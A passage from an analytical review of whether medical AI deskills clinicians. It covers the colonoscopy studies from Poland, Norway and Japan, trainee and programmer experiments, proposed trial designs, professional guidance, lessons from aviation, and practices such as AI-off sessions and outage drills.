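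The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, an ADR of 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). This means the odds of finding an adenoma (the number of patients with one found divided by the number with none found) fell by 31%. If AI caused the whole drop, then in about six of every 100 patients the doctors missed an adenoma they would have found a few months earlier.

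The fall varied by endoscopist and by centre. The ADR of the 14 male endoscopists went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance, while that of the five women went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The ADR dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre with the highest starting rate, but by only one and four percentage points at the two with the lowest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain some of this. Doctors who happen to have an unusually good three months tend to do less well in the next three, whatever software they use. That could explain why those with the highest rates fell most, but it would explain the fall in the whole group only if the group's overall rate had also been unusually high by chance that autumn.

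### What else changed in Poland

On 1 January 2022, midway through the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The four centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the extra work could have left doctors tired or rushed. But those figures exclude screening colonoscopies, which had stopped, so the doctors may not have been busier overall.

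A more serious worry is that the patients changed, since people further down a waiting list may have had less wrong with them. The later group included more men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), which should have raised the ADR, and was slightly younger (a median of 59, down from 62), which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the odds ratio. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, so the researchers could not adjust for it properly. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to colonoscopy without AI.

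The results on days with AI also suggest that the patients had changed. With the software on, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of 734 patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any software, though that difference could be chance. In an earlier randomised trial, the same product raised the ADR by about a fifth. If it did so here, doctors would have found adenomas in about 21% of these patients without it, close to the 22.4% they found on days without AI. All three figures fit a simple explanation in which the later patients had fewer adenomas and the doctors were as good as before. They also fit an explanation in which doctors became less careful both with and without AI, and the software made up only part of the loss.

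Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation. They conclude that if AI makes doctors worse on the days they work without it, randomised trials that compare days with and without AI exaggerate its benefit. Zhou replies that this depends on whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI, which few readers of those trials have checked.

Critics have also objected that neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly in the study, which would be odd if doctors had really lost skill (relayed in Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*). This objection is weak for the total number, which fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43 per colonoscopy, almost the same proportion as the fall in the ADR. The drop missed statistical significance because the count varies so much from patient to patient.

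The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones that are most likely to become cancer. Doctors found 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. These rates reflect only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, so the study could have missed a 20% drop. Still, the results give no sign that doctors were overlooking these more dangerous growths.

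Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could do so, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor who expects the software to draw a box around each polyp may search the screen less actively, and may keep doing so when the AI is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on. They have no record of how long the doctors in their own study spent inspecting the bowel. Inspection time strongly affects how many adenomas doctors find, and might have shown whether these doctors had started to hurry. Although the cause makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma the doctor misses, it matters to a hospital because a bad habit is probably easier to correct than a lost skill.

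### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both this paper and the Polish one, so the two results do not come from rival research groups.

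The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. AI raised the less experienced doctors' rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while it was in use. After the clinics removed it, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting level.

| Doctors | What they had to find | Before AI | Later, without AI | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
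|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | An adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The confidence intervals do not rule out a real loss. For the experienced Norwegians, the limits of the interval are a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. A decline as large as the Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely, but any odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 would fit both studies. The difference between the two odds ratios could be due to chance (a rough calculation gives *p* = 0.07).

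It is also unclear how much the experienced doctors relied on the AI. Their detection rate was no higher with it (26.7%) than before it (28.3%). Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software, and a few found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who take little notice of a tool are unlikely to come to depend on it, so taking it away from them is a poor test of how its loss affects doctors who do rely on it.

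The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret because three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. In the first phase, those three found polyps in 24.7% of patients, compared with 37.5% for the other four. In the last phase, the three found polyps in 10 of 56 patients (17.9%), compared with 38.8% for the other four. Fifty-six patients are too few to tell whether the three got worse. The group's apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3% arose mostly because the three did a smaller share of the colonoscopies in the last phase. The odds ratio of 1.03 is a better guide because it allows for differences between doctors.

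The less experienced doctors' later patients were also older (a median age of 61, compared with 56 in the first phase), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15%, compared with 26%). Both differences make a doctor more likely to find a polyp, and in this trial each extra five years of age raised the odds by about a fifth. The odds ratio of 1.03 does not adjust for these differences, so easier cases may have hidden a modest loss of skill.

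These doctors' unaided detection did not clearly rise, even though their last-phase colonoscopies came on average 17 months after their first-phase ones. AI may have slowed their learning, or they may have had little left to learn, since an earlier study found that trainees' detection rates levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies. A comparison group of trainees who never used AI would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

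### The Japanese study

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years, they compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They classed doctors as high detectors if their adenoma detection rate (ADR) had been at least 25% before the AI was installed, and as low detectors otherwise. They tracked each group with a cumulative sum, a running score that rises when a doctor finds an adenoma and falls when the doctor does not. The slope of the score shows how the doctor is performing against a set standard.

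In colonoscopies without AI, the high detectors' learning curves accelerated and the low detectors' curves did not change significantly. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, concludes that good endoscopists may learn from AI and keep what they learn. The study's abstract makes the slightly weaker claim that the high detectors "maintained a higher ADR". Regression to the mean should have lowered their detection rates, so even steady rates would be reassuring.

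The study took place at one hospital and excluded beginners, and according to the editorial, the research team included developers of the AI. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. The study compared colonoscopies with and without the software but had no comparison group of doctors who had never used it, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have improved even more without it.

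The editorial also describes the decline in the Polish study as greatest among less experienced endoscopists. Every doctor in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the study provides no evidence about beginners.

### Whether the three results conflict

Pedersen and colleagues think that timing may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance. The Norwegians had stopped using it altogether and may have lost any bad habits. The choice of measure could also matter. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing very small adenomas, which would fit their steady detection rate for advanced ones, a trial that counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more would miss this.

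Neither explanation fits Japan, where the hospital also used AI in some rooms and not others during the same period, and where the ADR counted small adenomas. The Japanese doctors' ADR may have dipped briefly in a way that does not show in three years of data, but a change in the Polish patients would explain all three results more simply, and it probably explains at least part of the Polish fall.

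The studies make a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists look unlikely. They do not rule out a temporary lapse in doctors who are used to having AI. Such a lapse is the main concern when a system fails without warning, because the doctors on duty will have been using it the day before. The Norwegian trial averaged results over the whole period after the AI was removed, so a bad first week would hardly have changed its figures. Pedersen and colleagues could check for a lapse by analysing each doctor's first 20 colonoscopies after the removal, though with only 13 doctors the estimate would be imprecise.

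### Evidence from outside colonoscopy

Field studies of deskilling in other specialties are hard to find. Margondai and colleagues count only one field study of skill loss from AI, the contested Polish one. They omit the Norwegian and Japanese studies, but they also list no study of radiologists, pathologists or cardiologists before and after they began using AI, and none of doctors who use LLMs. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* reports interviews in which clinicians feared that juniors would stop practising electrocardiogram interpretation, but interviews cannot measure whether anyone's skill has declined.

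Evidence from older technologies is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators became better at mathematics. They also cite a study in which people who relied on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory and lost more of it over three years. They suggest that generative AI may differ from a calculator because it takes over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but describe this as a hypothesis with little support so far.

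Some of the evidence on LLMs comes from a survey of 319 office workers, covering 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. That could mean AI discourages thinking, or that people sensibly think less about tasks they know AI does well. In either case, the survey doesn't show how well a doctor could diagnose a torn aorta without AI after two years of asking a chatbot first.

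### How a trainee might never acquire a skill

For trainees, the worry is never-skilling, which *AI In Dental Education* defines narrowly as "progression without AI-independent competence". By this definition, a never-skilled dentist may be excellent at using AI, and the training programme is largely at fault for letting them advance without checking what they could do without it.

Never-skilling happens most directly when trainees see the answer before attempting the problem. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* gives the example of a trainee surgeon planning treatment for a complicated fracture near a joint. Traditionally, the trainee reads the scan, examines the patient and proposes a plan, and a senior surgeon then challenges the reasoning. If an AI instead classifies the fracture and recommends an operation, the trainee may become good at verifying plans without learning to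 produce one. Even their ability to verify would probably be limited, because an experienced surgeon checks a plan partly by comparing it with the one they would have made.

Trainees may also misjudge when they need to work without help. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 157 first-year medical students examining virtual patients, in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. Students who don't realise they are weak in a subject have little reason to practise it, and may hand it to an AI whose answers they cannot check. The paper also distinguishes never-skilling from "mis-skilling", in which a trainee learns something wrong from the AI and believes it is correct. Mis-skilled doctors may be harder to identify because they are confident and can give reasons.

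Tsim and colleagues cite a survey of doctors in specialist training in which 85.5% used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI.

Direct evidence that this use has left clinical trainees less able is still lacking. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, a review of AI in medical training, describes a survey in which frequent users of AI rated their own critical thinking slightly lower. The review warns that reliance on AI can compromise diagnostic reasoning, but the survey is weak evidence of that because weaker students may use AI more, or frequent users may be more modest about their abilities.

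### Experiments on medical learners

The experiments on medical students mostly measure how they perform with AI, not what they can do afterwards. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 students to receive correct AI explanations, plausible but misleading ones, or none while answering 25 multiple-choice questions about patients. Compared with no explanation, misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly raise it.

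Teng's trial had a group without AI, so it shows that misleading explanations did harm, which the Pakistani trial of AI-trained doctors could not show. It is evidence of automation bias rather than never-skilling, because the students did not take a later test without AI. It also suggests that novices are poor at the checking that human sign-off would require. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, likewise found that students who had not yet begun hospital placements did not seem able to tell good influence from bad, although they gained most from AI when their own diagnoses were weakest.

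A longer study had a more favourable result. Xin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, followed 372 medical students through 12 months of supervised hospital placements with an AI diagnosis system. Students who used the system more had larger gains in critical thinking. However, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes only an association, and the students rated themselves. Keen students may both use a new system more and report more progress. The supervision may also have protected the students, because they would find it hard to leave the thinking to the software if a teacher asked for the reasoning behind a diagnosis.

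In radiology, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, asked eight trainees to score lung damage on 150 chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19. They scored 50 without AI, 50 with AI available on request and 50 with AI always visible. The trainees requested the AI's help on 70% of the X-rays where it was optional, and both AI conditions reduced their errors. They also resisted the AI's worst mistakes fairly well. When the AI was wrong by more than three points on the 18-point scale, the trainees' own errors averaged just under three points and grew little as the AI's grew. The study cannot show whether the trainees gained or lost skill, because nobody tested them again without AI.

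Other researchers have used AI as a teacher, with better results. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study of 12 trainees learning to classify breast ultrasound images. Afterwards, those who had learned with AI scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who had studied alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* reports that practising with AI helped students to recognise hip fractures, but that a similar exercise with chest X-rays brought no clear gain. The hip-fracture students practised on 100 cases and the others on only 15, and looking for one kind of fracture is easier than looking for many different problems. These studies are small, but they make it unlikely that exposure to AI in itself harms learning. Any harm probably depends on whether trainees still have to do the work themselves.

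### The programmers

The clearest experiment on that point comes from software engineering. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a collection of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had access to a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

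The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors of their own and had to fix them. If the same holds in medicine, using AI would most weaken trainees' ability to find its errors, which would lower *c*, the share of AI errors that a doctor catches.

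How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%. Another four who repeatedly asked it to find or fix their mistakes took the longest, at 31 minutes, and scored 24%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have chosen the more successful approaches. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainees in general practice commonly described forming their own diagnosis first, then using AI to challenge it, which resembles those approaches.

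The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment does not show whether the gap would have lasted a month or whether the AI group would have caught up with more practice. The experiment also differed greatly from medical training. Most participants were experienced programmers learning one new tool, whereas a medical student spends years learning a whole profession, with teachers and examinations. The effect in medicine could be smaller, because there are more chances to correct it, or larger, because the student has less knowledge to rely on.

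### A study that would settle the matter

Hospitals will not learn from records of AI use whether their clinicians are losing skills or never acquiring them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such data cover very large numbers of people but show only how they use the skills they have, not whether they are forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but so far they have been small. A decisive study would have to measure learning on a large scale, with random assignment, several years of follow-up and regular tests without AI.

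A trial of AI's effect on clinicians' skills would need to randomise doctors or training programmes. The Polish centres randomised days, which shows what AI does for patients on the day, but the same doctors work on days with and without AI, so there is no comparison group of doctors unexposed to it. For trainees, a sensible design would have three groups: one with AI from the start, one that receives it only after passing a test of basic competence, and one without it throughout. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting access until trainees have basic competence, and the second group would show whether that works. The third would show how much trainees improve with time alone, which the Norwegian and Japanese studies could not.

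Every six months, all the participants would diagnose the same set of recorded cases with the AI off. For life-threatening decisions the cases have to be recorded, because few trainees see enough patients with, for example, a torn aorta to be tested on their own patients. The set might include heart tracings, brain scans and the notes of patients with early sepsis, along with similar cases in which nothing dangerous was wrong. A separate test would measure how well trainees check the AI by including AI answers with errors, some of which the AI had made itself.

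Doctors may try harder when they know someone is testing them, so researchers should also measure how they do on ordinary working days when the AI is off. If doctors did well in the announced test but badly on ordinary days, they would still have the skill but have stopped using it. If they did badly in both, they would have lost it. In colonoscopy, recording how long each inspection took would help to explain any difference between test and ordinary-day results.

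The sample sizes needed are manageable. By the formula used earlier for trials, detecting a fall in the ADR from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 840 unaided colonoscopies in each group. Clustering by doctor raises this to about 2,500 per group, or 25 doctors, if each doctor contributes 100 colonoscopies and the clustering is modest (an intraclass correlation of 0.02). For trainees' test scores, the equivalent formula is *n* ≈ 16/*d*², where *d* is the difference between groups in standard deviations. Detecting a gap half as large as the programmers' 0.74 standard deviations would take about 120 trainees per group, which several large training programmes could supply between them.

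Keeping the group without AI from using it may be harder than recruiting participants. In Shen and Tamkin's early trial runs, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. A trainee with a phone can do the same on any ward, so researchers would have to supervise the tests and record what participants actually used. Withholding AI is easier to justify when its benefit to patients is uncertain, as it is for polyp detection. Where AI clearly helps patients, hospitals should not withhold it for the sake of research, but those that introduce it in stages could randomize the order.

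The last part of the study would test whether lost skill comes back. Some doctors who had used AI for years would stop using it, and the researchers would test them on the first day, after a week, after a month and after three months. If they recovered within a week, a hospital would mainly need extra staff at the start of an outage, but if they had not recovered after three months, it could not count on them to take over. Trainees who had never learned the skill would have nothing to recover, so the researchers would have to teach them from the beginning and record how long that took.

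## Which skills to keep, and how to maintain them

A study like that would take years, and trainees are learning with AI now. Professional bodies have therefore begun to say, based mostly on expert opinion, what clinicians should still be able to do.

### What professional bodies have agreed

The most detailed guidance is *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, which represents doctors who examine the gut with cameras, published it in December 2025. Yuichi Mori, who led the work, also co-wrote the Polish and Norwegian studies of polyp detection.

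In February 2024 the society invited all its individual members to apply to take part. It chose a task force of 25, partly for their experience with AI and teaching, and added three advisers in computer engineering and 65 more voters. The task force settled on four questions and searched the literature on each. It had hoped to use GRADE, the usual method for rating the certainty of medical evidence, but there were too few prospective studies, so it wrote six "good practice statements" based on expert opinion instead.

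The society then used a Delphi process, in which experts vote anonymously and, if they disagree, vote again after seeing how the group voted. In February 2025 the participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A statement passed if at least 80% of them rated it 4 or 5. All six statements passed in the first round, so there was no second round.

| Statement, shortened | Agreement |
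|---|---|
| Clinicians who use AI in endoscopy need basic competence in standard procedures | 93% |
| Endoscopists need a basic understanding of AI to evaluate and use it | 90% |
| Educational programmes should teach AI literacy, with practice on approved systems | 99% |
| Endoscopists should know the biases that affect how people use AI, such as automation bias and algorithm aversion | 93% |
| Training should teach endoscopists not to rely exclusively on AI for clinical decisions | 97% |
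| Hospitals should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate (ADR) before, during and after introducing AI | 92% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the people who drafted the statements also voted on them and few doctors would oppose basic competence. Fourteen of the 25 main authors declared interests such as fees, loaned equipment or patents, many involving companies that make endoscopes or AI. These companies gain little from a rule that doctors must be able to work without their products, though they could gain from the training courses, which the curriculum recommends that societies develop with industry.

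Because the evidence is so limited, Mori and colleagues make no recommendation in their curriculum on whether trainees should use AI from the start or only after learning the basics. Yet their first statement seems to rule out AI for anyone who is not yet competent. They acknowledge that no study directly supports that statement, and infer it from trials in which AI helped inexperienced doctors who already had basic skills. Someone who runs a training programme still has to choose. Starting without AI seems safer, because a programme can easily add AI later, whereas a trainee who never learned to search the bowel would have to go back to the beginning.

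In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) call for hands-on training and periodic "AI-off" practice to preserve independent reasoning. They do not specify how often AI-off practice should happen, and they mention it in the supporting text, not among the paper's five recommendations. The group reached agreement by discussion, without a Delphi process or a voting threshold.

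The British Society of Echocardiography, whose members examine the heart with ultrasound, also lists deskilling as a concern. In *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, Bennett, Wild and colleagues (2026) propose education in data, interpreting AI models and quality assurance as the remedy. This may help staff judge an AI's measurement of the heart, but it will not keep them practised at making the measurement themselves. Heart patients whom the society consulted came closer to addressing this, because they wanted staff to keep the same training and competence for times when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

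*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, in its guidance for sonographers, points out that the ability to do a task without AI overlaps with the ability to catch the AI's mistakes. A sonographer who has only ever measured anatomy with AI may lack the skill to notice when the AI has measured it wrongly. The paper also acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers.

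### What clinicians fear

In a widely reported US survey, Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling. The company paid for the survey and sells information software to hospitals, including the reference work UpToDate. The polling firm Ipsos questioned 203 physicians and 152 nurses from online panels in March 2026. With samples of that size, the difference between physicians and nurses could be due to chance.

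The report's question to these clinicians was "How concerned are you about deskilling?", which covers worry about colleagues and trainees as well as themselves. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes them as worried about losing their own skills. The distinction matters because in the AMA survey far more physicians worried about trainees' skills than about their own. The AMA's headline figure of 88% includes physicians who were only mildly concerned. Concern was greater among those with less than ten years in practice, who have had less time to build skill before AI arrived.

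The Wolters Kluwer survey also found that 73% of clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. The Pakistani trial, in which planted errors misled doctors who had 20 hours of AI training, suggests that many of these clinicians are overconfident. Most clinicians in the survey (77%) said they verify AI outputs, usually by checking a trusted database or the AI's sources. This is sensible, but a doctor may not have time for it in an emergency.

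### The case for letting some skills go

Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, asks which skills clinicians need to retain. He says that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is missing. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) contrasts this with the view of Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Cleveland, who thinks medicine has had this worry before and overcame it.

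Chehade remembers when surgeons began to operate on the abdomen through small cuts, with a camera and later with robots. He worried that younger surgeons who had never learned to open the abdomen would be unable to fix complications. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

This is one surgeon's recollection, but the general point is right. A skill is worth keeping for what it does for patients, and doctors have abandoned many skills without regret. However, Chehade's worry faded because surgeons found another way to treat the complications. Until then, patients needed a surgeon who could open the abdomen, and some still do, for example after severe injuries. A hospital can therefore let most of its surgeons lose a skill if enough others keep it and can reach the patient in time.

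In a letter about the Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, Davy van de Sande and other researchers in the Netherlands call the change it found "skill reallocation". When software reliably spots polyps, a doctor may search less intently and put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The idea is plausible, but they go too far in saying that the study shows it happening, because the study measured a fall in detection and did not measure whether the doctors had become better at anything else.

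### A test for which skills to keep

Four questions help to decide whether clinicians should keep a skill:

- How soon would a patient need help if the AI failed?
- Do clinicians need the skill to notice the AI's errors?
- Do trainees need it in order to learn other skills?
- What does it cost to maintain?

The table gives rough answers for four skills.

| Skill | Time to get help if the AI fails | Needed to notice AI errors | Needed to learn other skills | Cost of upkeep |
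|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a deteriorating patient | Minutes to hours | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Managing an airway | Minutes | Seldom | Partly | High |
| Reading an electrocardiogram (ECG) | Minutes to hours | Yes | Yes | Moderate |
| Calculating a dose by hand | Minutes in an emergency, otherwise longer | Only a rough estimate | Partly | Low |

Every nurse and doctor on a ward should be able to recognise a patient who is getting worse. When a sepsis alert system misses a case, staff get no warning, so the only protection is someone who notices that the patient is confused, breathing fast or a bad colour. Staff can practise this on every shift with little extra effort if they look at the patient instead of just waiting for the alert.

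Managing an airway means keeping a patient's breathing passage open, sometimes by putting a tube into the windpipe. A patient who cannot breathe may suffer brain damage within minutes, so there is no time to send for a specialist from another hospital. But placing a tube is difficult, and staying good at it takes regular practice on patients or mannequins. A hospital could reasonably expect all its acute-care staff to be able to give oxygen with a mask, and a smaller group to be able to place a tube, with at least one of that group always on duty.

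An emergency doctor has to read an ECG well enough to recognise a major heart attack or a dangerous rhythm when the software gives no warning or a wrong reading. Learning to read ECGs also teaches trainees how the heart's electrical activity relates to disease. Subtler findings can usually wait for a cardiologist, so most doctors could safely leave them to AI and specialists. Doctors can practise on recorded ECGs with known answers, which takes fairly few resources.

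Some parts of a skill can matter more than others. In dosing, clinicians need to keep a sense of what dose is plausible, but they can leave the exact arithmetic to a calculator or a printed chart. Suppose a child weighing 20 kilograms needs 2 milligrams of morphine, and the software misplaces the decimal point and recommends 20 milligrams. That dose could stop the child's breathing. A nurse who knows roughly what a child of that size should get will notice the error without calculating the exact dose.

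Whether practicing one skill helps clinicians learn others is the hardest question to answer in advance. *Deskilling dilemma* warns that reliance on AI could produce clinicians who do well in familiar, well-supported situations but struggle in new or ambiguous ones. A trainee who reads hundreds of ordinary ECGs may be learning what normal variation looks like, which helps in reading an unusual one. If so, a task that AI does well could still be worth teaching, though not necessarily worth requiring of doctors throughout their careers.

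Seniority is not a reliable guide to who has these skills. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that an experienced clinician can meet an illness they know little about. A hospital should therefore check which clinicians can recognise a torn aorta, for example, rather than rely on years of experience.

### What happened to pilots

Aviation has dealt with the same problem for longer. In a reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues cite *Flying the needles* (2016) as evidence that automation has reduced pilots' manual skills. In that study, Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

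Thinking skills may be easier to lose than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots mostly still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

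The sample of sixteen pilots is small, but the result is relevant to medicine because diagnosis resembles the tasks that the pilots found hard. The result also suggests that people can use automation without losing a skill if they keep following the problem themselves. A doctor who diagnoses each patient while the AI does the same may lose less skill than one who waits for its answer.

Aviation authorities also require recent practice. In the United States, a pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. To fly by instruments alone, for example in cloud, a pilot must also have made six instrument approaches in the previous six months, among other tasks. A pilot who falls short keeps their licence but must practise or pass a check before carrying passengers or flying by instruments again. Airlines also test their pilots regularly in simulators.

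Medicine could likewise treat lapses as a reason for practice, not as misconduct. Copying the counts would be less useful, because a count shows that someone has done a task recently, but not how well. The Polish endoscopists performed an average of 34 colonoscopies without AI in three months, far more than the landings a pilot needs, and their unaided detection rate was still lower than before.

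### Ways to keep a skill in use

An AI-off session is scheduled work or practice without AI, to maintain or test unaided performance. Van de Sande and his colleagues suggest holding these sessions during routine work or in simulation. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend them for trainees, with extra teaching on serrated polyps, which look different from adenomas and are harder to spot. Because practice time is limited, it makes sense to concentrate on what the AI is likely to miss.

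The evidence for AI-off sessions is mostly indirect. Lenharo describes a study of accountants who lost automated software they had used for more than ten years and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Regular practice would presumably have helped, but it may not be enough. After AI arrived, doctors in the Polish study still did 47% of the colonoscopies without it. If the fall in their detection rate was a real loss of skill, working without AI nearly half the time did not prevent it. AI-off sessions may need to include feedback, such as a colleague reviewing the video for missed polyps. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

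Switching off AI can also harm patients. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 34%, clinicians working without it will find adenomas in about six fewer patients per 100 colonoscopies. Missing small polyps may be acceptable because they usually grow slowly, but switching off an alert that saves lives would be hard to justify.

Doctors can avoid much of this harm by forming their own judgement before seeing the AI's. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the doctor practises on every case. This takes slightly longer. Trials of the method measured only immediate accuracy, so they do not show whether it preserves skill over several years. It is most practical for ECGs, scans and suspected sepsis. It suits colonoscopy less well, because a doctor who saw the AI's findings only at the end would have to go back through the bowel to remove any missed polyps.

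The doctor should record their judgement, even in a few words, before the AI's answer appears. Otherwise a busy doctor can glance at the patient, open the AI's answer and sincerely believe they had already thought of it.

Simulation with planted AI errors trains clinicians to judge an AI's recommendations. They work through recorded cases in which some of the recommendations are wrong, then find out which ones they should have rejected. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert. Hospitals should use recorded cases because a false recommendation in a live case could kill the patient.

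These exercises can measure both quantities in the sign-off condition, *c* (the share of AI errors that a doctor catches) and *o* (the share of correct outputs that the doctor overrides). Both need measuring because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Doctors may also come away too suspicious if a third of the recommendations in the exercise are wrong but the real system errs once in a hundred cases. Telling them the real error rate and scoring wrongful overrides should reduce that risk. Real mistakes from the hospital's own AI work better than invented ones because they show how that system tends to fail.

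It is not yet clear how well this training works. The endoscopy curriculum reports no established way to eliminate automation bias or the other biases it lists, and no study of training designed to improve how people interact with AI. The later trial of a traffic light for AI advice tested a change in what doctors see, not a lasting change in their skill. In the pooled results, human–AI teams did better with feedback, which is encouraging, but few of those experiments involved doctors.

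Outage drills test whether a whole ward can take over when software fails. In a drill for sepsis alerts, the organisers would hide the alerts from the ward without warning and measure how long staff take to notice. An outage is hard to notice because it looks the same as a day with no alerts. Staff would then have to list the patients whom the software had been watching and examine them. If there are 40 such patients and each check takes five minutes, one nurse needs more than three hours and four nurses need 50 minutes. The drill might therefore reveal a shortage of staff, which individual training would not fix. A clinician in another room should still see the alerts and be able to stop the drill if a patient needs urgent help.

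The studies of ransomware attacks show why hospitals should prepare for outages, but they did not test drills. Drills are still worth running because they can expose simple faults that are easy to correct, such as an out-of-date telephone list.

Periodic tests without AI measure an individual's own skill. In a study of robotic surgery training, *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, software showed trainees the path an expert would take when stitching a wound in a kidney outside the body. The trainees also had three test sessions without guidance. In the final assessment, those who had trained with the AI did better than the control group on six key measures. Because the trainees did the stitching themselves, the result is weak evidence about AI that does a task for the trainee. The sessions without guidance were necessary because results from the guided sessions alone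 could not have shown whether the trainees had learned anything.

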